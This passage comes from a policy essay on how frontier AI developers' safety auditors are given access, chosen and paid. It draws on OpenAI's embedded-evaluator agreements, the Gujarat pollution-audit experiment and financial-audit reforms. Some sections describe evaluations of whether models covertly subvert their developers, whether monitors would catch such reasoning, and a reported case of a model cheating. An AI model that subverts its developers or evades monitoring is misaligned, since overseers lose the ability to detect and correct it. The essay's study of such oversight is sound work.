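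Apollo was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator that works inside a developer with access to internal models, data and staff, so it had an interest in this conclusion. Its account of past practice is also a little too negative about OpenAI. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that outsiders have tested early checkpoints before deployment since GPT-4. But testing a checkpoint only shows what the model does when an evaluator prompts it, not how the company trained it or how the company's staff use it, so most of Apollo's argument still holds.

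A better objection is that outsiders may not understand what they see. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than a third party could learn. It answers that looking for deception takes different skills from building models, and that an outside team can develop those skills by working with several developers. That only works if outside assessment becomes normal, because a team that one company invites once won't see enough training runs to learn to interpret them well.

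### The cost in secrecy and security

Developers also worry about a team that moves between them, because it learns the secrets of several competitors. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Every extra account with access to a model's parameters also gives thieves another way to steal them.

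The summer pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, shows how strict the precautions can be. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI accompanied both on site and issued their devices, which never left the premises. The researchers had access to internal code, internal documents and some of the technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future.

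Two researchers found several serious flaws in three weeks despite the access precautions. The limits on publication did more harm, because readers of the summary couldn't tell whether it included most of the findings or very few. They also don't know whether the flaws remain. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

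Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need confidentiality, to protect test questions they have kept back. Working on a company's devices makes this harder, since the company may be able to read whatever the evaluator types. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss safeguards that would protect both sides when evaluators work remotely.

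Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. This may help an auditor sort millions of transcripts, but the auditor would then have to trust the summariser, which could be the company's own model. The auditor should at least choose the questions and check a random sample of summaries against the originals.

Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. Readers of a company's accounts, for example, don't see the invoices but rely on an auditor who did. Similarly, an outside party can study secret training records and publish only its conclusion, as Apollo Research suggests. This arrangement fails if the company can change the conclusion.

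### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase of embedded assessments. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and Transluce is a research nonprofit. OpenAI linked the agreements to its promise of independent assessment under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The first assessments cover models in training and in internal use.

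| Evaluator | What it assesses | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
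| Transluce | Gaps and possible improvements in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations after training | Those evaluations |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internals of models, analysed on Goodfire's platform |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

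The best-documented agreement is Apollo's, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months and examine four claims:

1. Training gave the models no incentive for subversion (covertly working against their developers).
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
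4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will cover the methods, conclusions and limits, including any questions Apollo could not assess. The claims depend on one another. If the fourth is false, for instance, a lack of recorded attempts is weak evidence for the third, because OpenAI might have missed attempts.

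Testing a developer's safety claims makes an audit easier to judge, because each claim can turn out to be false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify such claims. The weakness of this design is that nobody is assigned to examine dangers the claims don't cover.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and read the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and whatever reasoning is available. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

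OpenAI chose the training run, but within that run and the agreed access, METR would set its own priorities and decide which searches and experiments to try. It can also draw its own sample of 1,000 training records from the run. Since the run is the company's largest, it is a sensible choice, and OpenAI would find it hard to swap in a more flattering one.

Goodfire's agreement is the least like an audit. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the agreement looks a lot like contract work. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but a standards body shouldn't count it as independent verification.

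Together, the agreements go beyond AAL-1, since outsiders get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. They probably fall short of AAL-2 because the assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, while AAL-2 requires looking at risks across the whole company.

### Redactions and conversations with staff

Apollo's agreement handles redactions better than the summer pilot did. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can still assess them, so OpenAI can't remove findings secretly.

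Confidentiality is a broad ground, though, because nearly everything inside an AI company is confidential. An unfavourable finding will usually rest on confidential evidence, so OpenAI will seldom need to give the forbidden reason. The public might see a conclusion such as "we found evidence of subversion in training" without being able to judge how serious the subversion was. Apollo's right to explain the gap reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

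The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can't publish information based on these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can publish that fact and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Requiring a second source makes the report more reliable, because employees misremember, repeat rumours and sometimes hold grudges, and a visitor can misunderstand a technical remark. But some facts can be learned only from conversations. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her manager told the team, in a meeting with no minutes, to stop looking into a certain kind of alarm. No log will confirm it, so OpenAI would have to attest to something that embarrasses it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish only that it had declined, and readers couldn't tell whether the matter was grave or trivial.

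Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak freely only with OpenAI employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This is most likely to discourage staff with something awkward to report, who might never speak to Apollo. According to OpenAI, assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and there is a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally, but both routes go through the company.

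### How the agreements compare with the promises

Anthropic was the first to pledge to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge of "employee-like access" on 12 September 2026. TecnoAndroid reported in November that OpenAI seemed to be the first company to act on the idea, which would mean Anthropic had not yet acted on its pledge.

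In the NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz seems right that people should welcome the agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, while recognising that they don't meet Altman's commitment. He adds that OpenAI's announcement cites the Accord but not the September pledge, which could be a sign that the company is retreating from the pledge.

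One problem is that "employee-like" access has no exact definition. Many employees can open only the files they need for their own jobs, so a company could give an evaluator very little access and still claim to have kept its promise.

Six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, proposed a better standard. More than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks companies to give evaluators the same access to relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. An auditor could check this by comparing the permissions on an evaluator's account with those on a senior employee's.

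| Condition in the letter | OpenAI's terms for Apollo |
|---|---|
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data of customers and other third parties | Material for agreed claims, specific models and set periods |
| Candid one-to-one contact with relevant staff | Contact with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Public release of findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process on listed grounds | Apollo publishes its conclusions, but OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence |
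| Openness about the evaluator's access and terms | Apollo may explain its terms and limits publicly |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Four evaluators |

OpenAI meets the last two conditions fairly well and falls short of the others to varying degrees. People from METR and Transluce signed the letter in a personal capacity, and their organisations then accepted OpenAI's offer. The organisations may reasonably have decided that limited access was better than none.

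Evaluators can also become cautious because they hope for better access later and know that a company may not invite them back after a harsh report. The letter recommends the Forum's own standard for independent evaluation, AEF-1, as an example. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1 can't prevent companies from using future access to influence current evaluations. He also doubts the independence of the Forum's members because of their funding and their staff's ties to AI companies, which bears on who should choose and pay evaluators.

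Earlier in 2026, several companies accepted an arrangement that was broader in one respect. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, the model's raw reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed the companies as well as the models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of at each release. But the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so here too publication was more restricted than access.

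### What an access contract needs

Each of these arrangements has a gap that a contract could close. A standards body could put the following terms into every member's contract with its auditor. The time limits are illustrative.

1. **Scope.** The auditor chooses its own samples from a complete list of models, training runs and incidents, and can check the list against computing records. It may ask for anything relevant outside the agreed scope, and its report lists every refusal.
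2. **Publication.** The auditor writes the conclusions and may publish adverse ones without the member's approval. The member has ten working days to point out factual errors, and the auditor decides whether to correct them.
3. **Redaction.** The member may remove a passage only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, personal privacy, security or public safety. It names the ground for each passage, and the redaction lapses after a year unless the member justifies it again.
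4. **Notice.** The public report marks each redaction, gives its ground and explains how it affects the conclusions. It does the same for anything the member never supplied.
5. **Staff contact.** Any employee may speak to the auditor in private without telling the company. The member may not ask who did, or punish anyone for it.
6. **Staff statements.** The member has ten working days to confirm or deny a statement, and silence counts as a refusal. If it refuses, the auditor may still publish the statement, labelled as unconfirmed, when two employees with first-hand knowledge have separately given the same account.
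7. **The board.** The auditor can take its full, unredacted report directly to the board committee that oversees safety.
8. **Retests.** When the member claims to have fixed a flaw, the auditor may test the fix and publish the result.

The grounds in the third term come from the Forum's letter, but a company could still misuse them by describing almost any training method as intellectual property. Someone other than the member therefore has to settle disputes. The standards body could appoint a reviewer with the right security clearance to read the disputed passage and rule within a few weeks. Until then the passage would stay hidden, because publication can't be undone, but the report would state that the passage is in dispute.

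Companies will probably resist the sixth term most. Two employees can share the same mistake, and in a small team the company may guess who spoke. The auditor should leave out details that identify a source, and if it can't, the employee should decide whether the statement is published. The member can also publish its own version next to the statement. The sixth term would still sometimes lead auditors to publish a false accusation. I think it is worse that, under Apollo's present terms, a true accusation can go unpublished indefinitely unless the records contain evidence of it, because the audit is meant to check the company's word.

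In return, auditors should work on secure devices, keep one developer's secrets from another and accept penalties for leaks. The member should not copy the auditor's unpublished tests or train on them.

The European Commission's AI Office is also seeking expert advice on embedded evaluations through its *Call for participants*, so official terms may follow. Until common terms exist, each company can negotiate its own and turn to a less demanding evaluator if the first asks for too much. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement to prevent this.

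## Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor

Standard contract terms would stop a developer from negotiating down an auditor's access, but the developer could still hire an auditor who rarely finds problems. Under the White House Accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor and decides whether to rehire it. An auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient with the client, even if neither mentions it.

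### When honest reporting pays

Consider an auditor who has found a serious flaw and cares only about money. Let *R* be the profit it expects from the client in future, and *d* the added chance that the client dismisses it after an adverse report. Reporting the flaw then costs the auditor *d* × *R* on average. If it hides the flaw, it runs a chance *q* of getting caught and paying a penalty *P*, which includes fines, lawsuits and lost business. The auditor reports honestly only if

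*q* × *P* ≥ *d* × *R*.

If *R* is $5 million and *d* is 0.6, both invented numbers, honesty costs the auditor $3 million on average. If only one false report in ten is discovered, the penalty must reach $30 million before honesty is worth it financially. The table gives the penalty needed for other values, with *R* still at $5 million.

| Chance that a false report is caught | Client dismisses freely (*d* = 0.6) | Dismissal is difficult (*d* = 0.1) | Client cannot dismiss (*d* = 0) |
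|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30 million | $5 million | None |
| 20% | $15 million | $2.5 million | None |
| 50% | $6 million | $1 million | None |

An organisation can't pay more than it owns, so a $30 million fine deters a small evaluator no more than any other fine that would bankrupt it. A standards body will usually prevent more false reports by making evaluators harder to dismiss, or false reports easier to catch, than by raising the fine.

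The last column is too optimistic, because an auditor can also save money by skipping the work. If that saves *s*, the condition becomes *q* × *P* ≥ *d* × *R* + *s*. If *s* is $1 million and the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the penalty must be at least $10 million even when the client can't dismiss the auditor. Protecting auditors from dismissal without checking their work could therefore lead them to do less of it.

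*R* can also be larger than the profit from one client, since other developers may avoid an auditor known for harsh reports. It doesn't have to be money, because an evaluator that charges no fee may still want the company to give it access again next year.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing these incentives works comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the Gujarat state pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

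Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. A certified firm visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the regulator, but the factory chose and paid the firm. As safeguards, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. Even so, factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

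All 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat entered the experiment. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
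3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also rechecked a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported 7 percent of factories as over the legal limit for suspended particles in the air, but the researchers found 59 percent over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

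| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors put at 75 to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the rechecks put there | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, though the particle readings still bunched suspiciously below the limit. In the second year 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. Better incentives made a large difference in Gujarat. They should have made little difference if auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial however hard they try, as earlier research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests.

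Factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

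### Which of the four changes worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the parts, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Testing each part separately would have taken many more factories. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some parts would work alone. An auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings if no one rechecked them, and could still attract clients through a reputation for leniency if auditors weren't assigned at random.

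Reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. This suggests that the incentive mattered, but the researchers did not randomise that change, so something else could have caused the rise. The higher fee alone probably did not make auditors report accurately. Collecting real samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per factory, while its average payment rose by only 21,000, so inventing the readings would still have been more profitable for a typical auditor if nobody had checked.

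### What carries over to AI

The AI audit market of 2026 resembles Gujarat's old system in that the company chooses the auditor and pays any fee, and nobody routinely repeats the auditor's work. Gujarat's experience suggests that looking for auditors of good character is not enough, since the same audit firms reported different results under different rules.

Rechecking an audit will be harder in AI than in pollution control, where a second engineer can sample the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the two readings. Only some of the work in an AI audit can be checked this way. A second team could rerun an evaluation and see whether the results fall within a tolerance set in advance, or regrade a random sample of transcripts. But whether a company's monitoring is adequate is a matter of judgment, so a second team could disagree with the auditor without either being dishonest.

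The pool of auditors is also much smaller, with only a handful of evaluators able to assess a frontier developer, compared with 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If a standards body had eight approved auditors, but three lacked the right expertise for a particular audit, two had sold the developer other services and two employed people who owned its shares, only one would be left and random assignment would be impossible. Each new auditor also learns the developer's secrets, which was less of a concern when auditing factory waste water.

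Gujarat's regulator also had powers that no AI standards body has. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the factories. Truthful reports changed how factories behaved because the regulator acted on them. The new system's fees came from money raised for the research, so the experiment doesn't show whether factories, or AI developers, would agree to fund auditors they can't choose. About 30 percent of the factories filed no audit in the first year even though the law required one, and AI developers can leave a voluntary standard without breaking any law.

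### Credit ratings

Finance offers a larger but less clear-cut example. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the seller of a loan or bond usually pays for its rating. Before the 2008 crash, banks packaged large numbers of loans and paid agencies to rate the packages. Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency hesitated to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused lost business immediately, but any penalty for inaccurate ratings would come years later.

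Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that fit the incentive condition. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that a company-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which is what a larger *R* should produce. Griffin and Tang found that within a single agency, the team that monitored ratings after issue judged loan packages more accurately than the team closer to the sales side.

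In 2008 New York's attorney general agreed with the credit rating agencies to require upfront payment for ratings. This makes the fee depend less on the result, but the seller still chooses the agency, so a lenient agency gets more work.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms

Financial auditing has gone further. The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and looked the other way when signs of fraud appeared, according to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose main reforms affect different parts of the incentive condition:

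- A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, appoints, pays and oversees the auditor. This should lower *d*, because the directors have less to lose from an adverse report than the managers who prepared the accounts.
- An auditor may not sell the same client most kinds of consulting, which lowers *R*.
- The partner who leads an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, which limits personal loyalty. It does little to *R*, because the firm keeps the client.
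- A separate oversight board registers auditors of public companies, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. This raises *q* and *P*.

The client still pays, and its board can still change auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator testified for mandatory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in their 2013 study that they knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Rotation might not have fixed the problem. Gujarat's old system already had a three-year limit, but factories could move from one lenient firm to another.

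Penalties also remain uneven. Andersen's clients deserted it and the firm collapsed, but Scholl points out that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. He gives the example of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose accountants were fined $745,000. In the invented example above, honesty costs the auditor $3 million on average, so a $745,000 fine would not deter false reports even if every one were discovered.

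The Accord takes the board committee from this model but leaves out the committee's most useful power, which is choosing the auditor. Under the December timetable, management could hire the auditor before the directors who will read the auditor's reports have met.

### Five ways to pay

A client fee is one way to fund an audit. The main options differ in how much work they can fund, whether they attract people with the right skills, and how easily somebody can capture the auditor (bend its judgement to their own interest).

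| Who pays | Capture | Capacity | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client | High risk, since the client can switch to a milder auditor | Grows with demand | Fees can attract specialists |
| A levy on all members, with assigned auditors | Low risk from one member, higher from all of them together | Grows with the levy | Good, if the draw takes account of skills |
| Government | Little risk from fees, more from politics | Depends on the budget | Hard to match industry salaries, but access to secret information |
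| Philanthropy | Depends on the donors and their investments | Can grow or shrink quickly | Strong on the risks that donors care about |
| An insurer | Low risk where the insurer would pay for the harm | Limited while few AI risks are insured | Strong on pricing risk, weak so far on AI |

A levy with assigned auditors comes closest to the Gujarat design and is the best choice for a standards body whose members will accept it. The main danger is that the members control the body. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would accredit auditors, and its founders are three of the companies those auditors would assess. If members can together remove a harsh auditor from the list, every auditor will know that *d* has risen again.

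Government funding takes the fee out of the client's control but exposes the evaluator to political pressure. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that President Trump has signalled that he will not interfere with AI companies because he does not want to impede the industry's growth. An evaluator whose budget depends on his administration might hesitate to publish bad news about a leading American company. Government evaluators may also be underfunded, given the doubts about the resources of CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

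An insurer that pays for accidents has a good reason to want an honest inspection, and there is a precedent for combining insurance with inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe how it became the first TÜV, part of a family of inspection bodies that now test products ranging from cars to medical devices.

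That reason applies only to losses up to the policy limit. If a developer has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm and an audit would halve that chance, the audit saves society $50 million on average. But if the insurer's liability is capped at $100 million, the audit saves the insurer only $500,000 on average, so the insurer won't pay more than that for it. Insurers are therefore more useful for frequent, moderate harms than for catastrophes.

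### Who funds the evaluators now

Philanthropy pays for much of the outside assessment of frontier AI. METR, which has inspected models and monitoring at several leading companies, runs on donations and raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Pew Charitable Trusts, the Sijbrandij Foundation and organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable resources and has long funded work on AI risk. METR says that it takes no money from companies whose models it evaluates, or from their employees. Under that policy, METR cannot accept a fee from OpenAI for investigating the break-in at Hugging Face.

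This removes the ordinary conflict over fees, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta still give METR access to their models and free use of them for testing. If they stopped doing so, METR would lose much of its ability to evaluate models. Its *R* is therefore access instead of profit, and a company can withdraw that access without giving a reason.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits, accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies, whom METR's policy would exclude. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14. Another donor is the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain business if audits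 become common. Brundage takes the employees' donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability. He may well be right, but employees often own shares in the companies they work for. This conflict of interest is less serious for an advocate like AVERI than it would be for an auditor that signs reports on those companies.

### Shared donors and staff

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that refusing company money is not enough to make an evaluator independent. Bak-Coleman traced the funding and careers behind the AI Evaluator Forum, whose twelve member organisations include METR. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight had been a policy adviser at OpenAI and a programme director at a charity linked to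 effective altruism. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust inspectors of BP and Shell who had the same kind of backing.

Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He expects evaluators to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He argues that the structure matters more than any individual's conduct or intentions.

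METR bans donations from AI companies and their staff, which partly addresses the concern by blocking the most direct route for influence. Its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and on OpenAI's monitoring were also unflattering to the company, which is some evidence of independence, though outsiders can't know what evaluators left out. Bak-Coleman documents connections but no case in which one of them changed a finding.

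It is also unclear which way shared donors would influence an evaluator's findings. A donor who owns shares in an AI company benefits from a favourable report, but a donor who fears catastrophe may prefer an alarming one. El Destape reports that the White House adviser David Sacks has criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. His criticism raises a third suspicion, that an evaluator with ties to one developer might be lenient to it and hard on its rivals.

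A ban on everyone with past ties to frontier developers would leave very few auditors, because most people who know how frontier models work learned it at one. Koivula and Tlaie add that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on selling other services. A standards body could also have organisations with different donors recheck each other's work, which helps even when nobody knows whom the bias favours.

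### Accredited commercial auditors

*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), which gives an established audit firm's view, also objects that the Accord sets no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. She also recommends that, where appropriate, a separate body accredit auditors by checking that they are competent and impartial.

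Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of this kind, so her proposal would bring her firm business. Much of the proposal is still sensible. Commercial firms have long experience in checking records and internal controls, and the Accord consists largely of internal controls. One of her examples is a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and then reviews them favourably. A nonprofit evaluator that advises a company on its tests and later audits them has the same conflict of interest.

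Accreditation mainly guards against incompetence. It doesn't lower *d* if an accredited firm can still lose a client by reporting a flaw. Gujarat's auditors and the credit rating agencies were all certified. Scholl makes the same objection to plans for government-licensed verification organisations, which developers would choose themselves. Accreditation does more for honesty if the accrediting body rechecks a sample of the work and removes firms that file false reports, because this raises *q* and *P*.

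Neither group has all the necessary skills yet. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers use them, while assurance firms know how to assess governance and evidence. The US accountants' body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company have announced one attempt to combine these skills, which pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. For a frontier developer, a joint team is probably better than waiting for either group to learn the other's skills.

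### Auditor rules in state law

American states have begun to write rules for AI auditors that a voluntary standard could copy. The most detailed are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From 2028, a developer that builds very large models and has annual revenue above $500 million must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and reporting.

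The auditor must have demonstrated competence, which includes having technical experts in frontier model safety, either as employees or on contract. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The audit report must name the people who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

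The ban on payment by results is useful but doesn't remove the auditor's main incentive to please the developer. An auditor paid the same fee for a good or bad report can still lose next year's contract over a bad one. The Act requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor, so the developer can switch auditors every year. The audit section doesn't set a minimum term, limit dismissal, or require the board or the state to approve the choice. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is hard to tell whether free use of a developer's models would count.

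California has concentrated on who may work as an AI auditor. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills. One, AB 1405, creates a state registry with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits. Under the other law, SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. The Coalition, which advised on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones, adds that Virginia has ordered a study on licensing such organisations.

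Amendments to AB 1405 tightened limits on people moving between auditors and the companies they audit, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The bill also conditionally exempts licensed accountants from some of its independence and reporting rules, according to a California Legislature digest stored in June 2026. This avoids duplication, because accountants already have their own independence rules. But those rules were written for financial audits, so it is worth checking whether they cover, for instance, an expert on the audit team who used to train the client's models.

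A registry can exclude unqualified auditors and punish dishonest ones, so it is a reasonable substitute for part of what the US accounting oversight board does. But as with Illinois, these summaries describe no rule that stops the developer from choosing its own auditor.

### A model clause

A voluntary standard can go further than these laws because its members can agree in advance to give up the choice of auditor. The clause below does this, with illustrative time limits and percentages.

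1. *Appointment.* The standards body keeps a public list of approved auditors. A panel that includes no employee, shareholder or contractor of any member decides who joins and leaves the list. The panel draws the member's auditor by lot from those with the necessary expertise and no conflict of interest. The member may object within ten working days, only on the ground of a conflict or a security risk, and the panel decides.
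2. *Conflicts.* The auditor sells the member no other service during its term or for a year afterwards. Nobody on the audit team owns shares in the member or has worked for it in the past two years. The auditor publishes the name of every donor or client that supplies more than 5 percent of its income, with any known stakes in AI developers.
3. *Term.* The auditor serves for three years and may not audit the same member again for the next three.
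4. *Fee.* The standards body sets the fee before the draw, from a published schedule that covers the full cost of the work and a modest margin. It pays the auditor from a levy on all members, whatever the auditor finds.
5. *Rechecks.* Each year the panel picks a random fifth of the auditor's tests and record reviews, and a second auditor repeats them without notice. An auditor whose errors repeatedly favour the member loses its place on the list.
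6. *Dismissal.* The member may not dismiss the auditor. The panel may do so for a serious breach of security, an undisclosed conflict or persistently poor work. It publishes its reasons, and the auditor first files everything it has found so that its successor can continue.
7. *Withdrawal.* A member that leaves the standard pays its share of the levy until the end of the auditor's term and lets the auditor finish any audit under way. The standards body publishes the report.

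Members will probably ask for a free veto in the first term, which would let them reject an auditor without giving a reason. This would restore part of the auditor's old incentive to be lenient. With five eligible auditors and one veto, a lenient auditor has a one in four chance of the next contract if the member vetoes someone else, while a harsh auditor has no chance because the member would veto it, so *d* is 0.25. If *R* is $5 million and the chance of catching a false report is one in five, the necessary penalty rises from zero to $6.25 million.

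The seventh term is meant to stop a member from getting rid of its auditor by resigning when an audit starts to go badly. A contract can make the company pay for the rest of the period, but forcing it to keep opening its records would be harder. The standards body could at least publish what the auditor had found by then and the date the company withdrew.

A company that can't dismiss its auditor may still dismiss employees who talk to the auditor. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, the clause protecting the auditor from dismissal needs to be paired with the access contract's protection for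 staff, because the auditor can't report what employees are afraid to tell it.

Qualified auditors are so few that a standards body may have only two or three to draw from at first. It could begin by assigning joint teams of a technical evaluator from one organisation and a separate assurance firm, and let the panel choose where a lottery is impossible. Taking the choice away from the member matters most for the auditor's incentives, and it works even with a list of two.

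## Sanctions for members that fail

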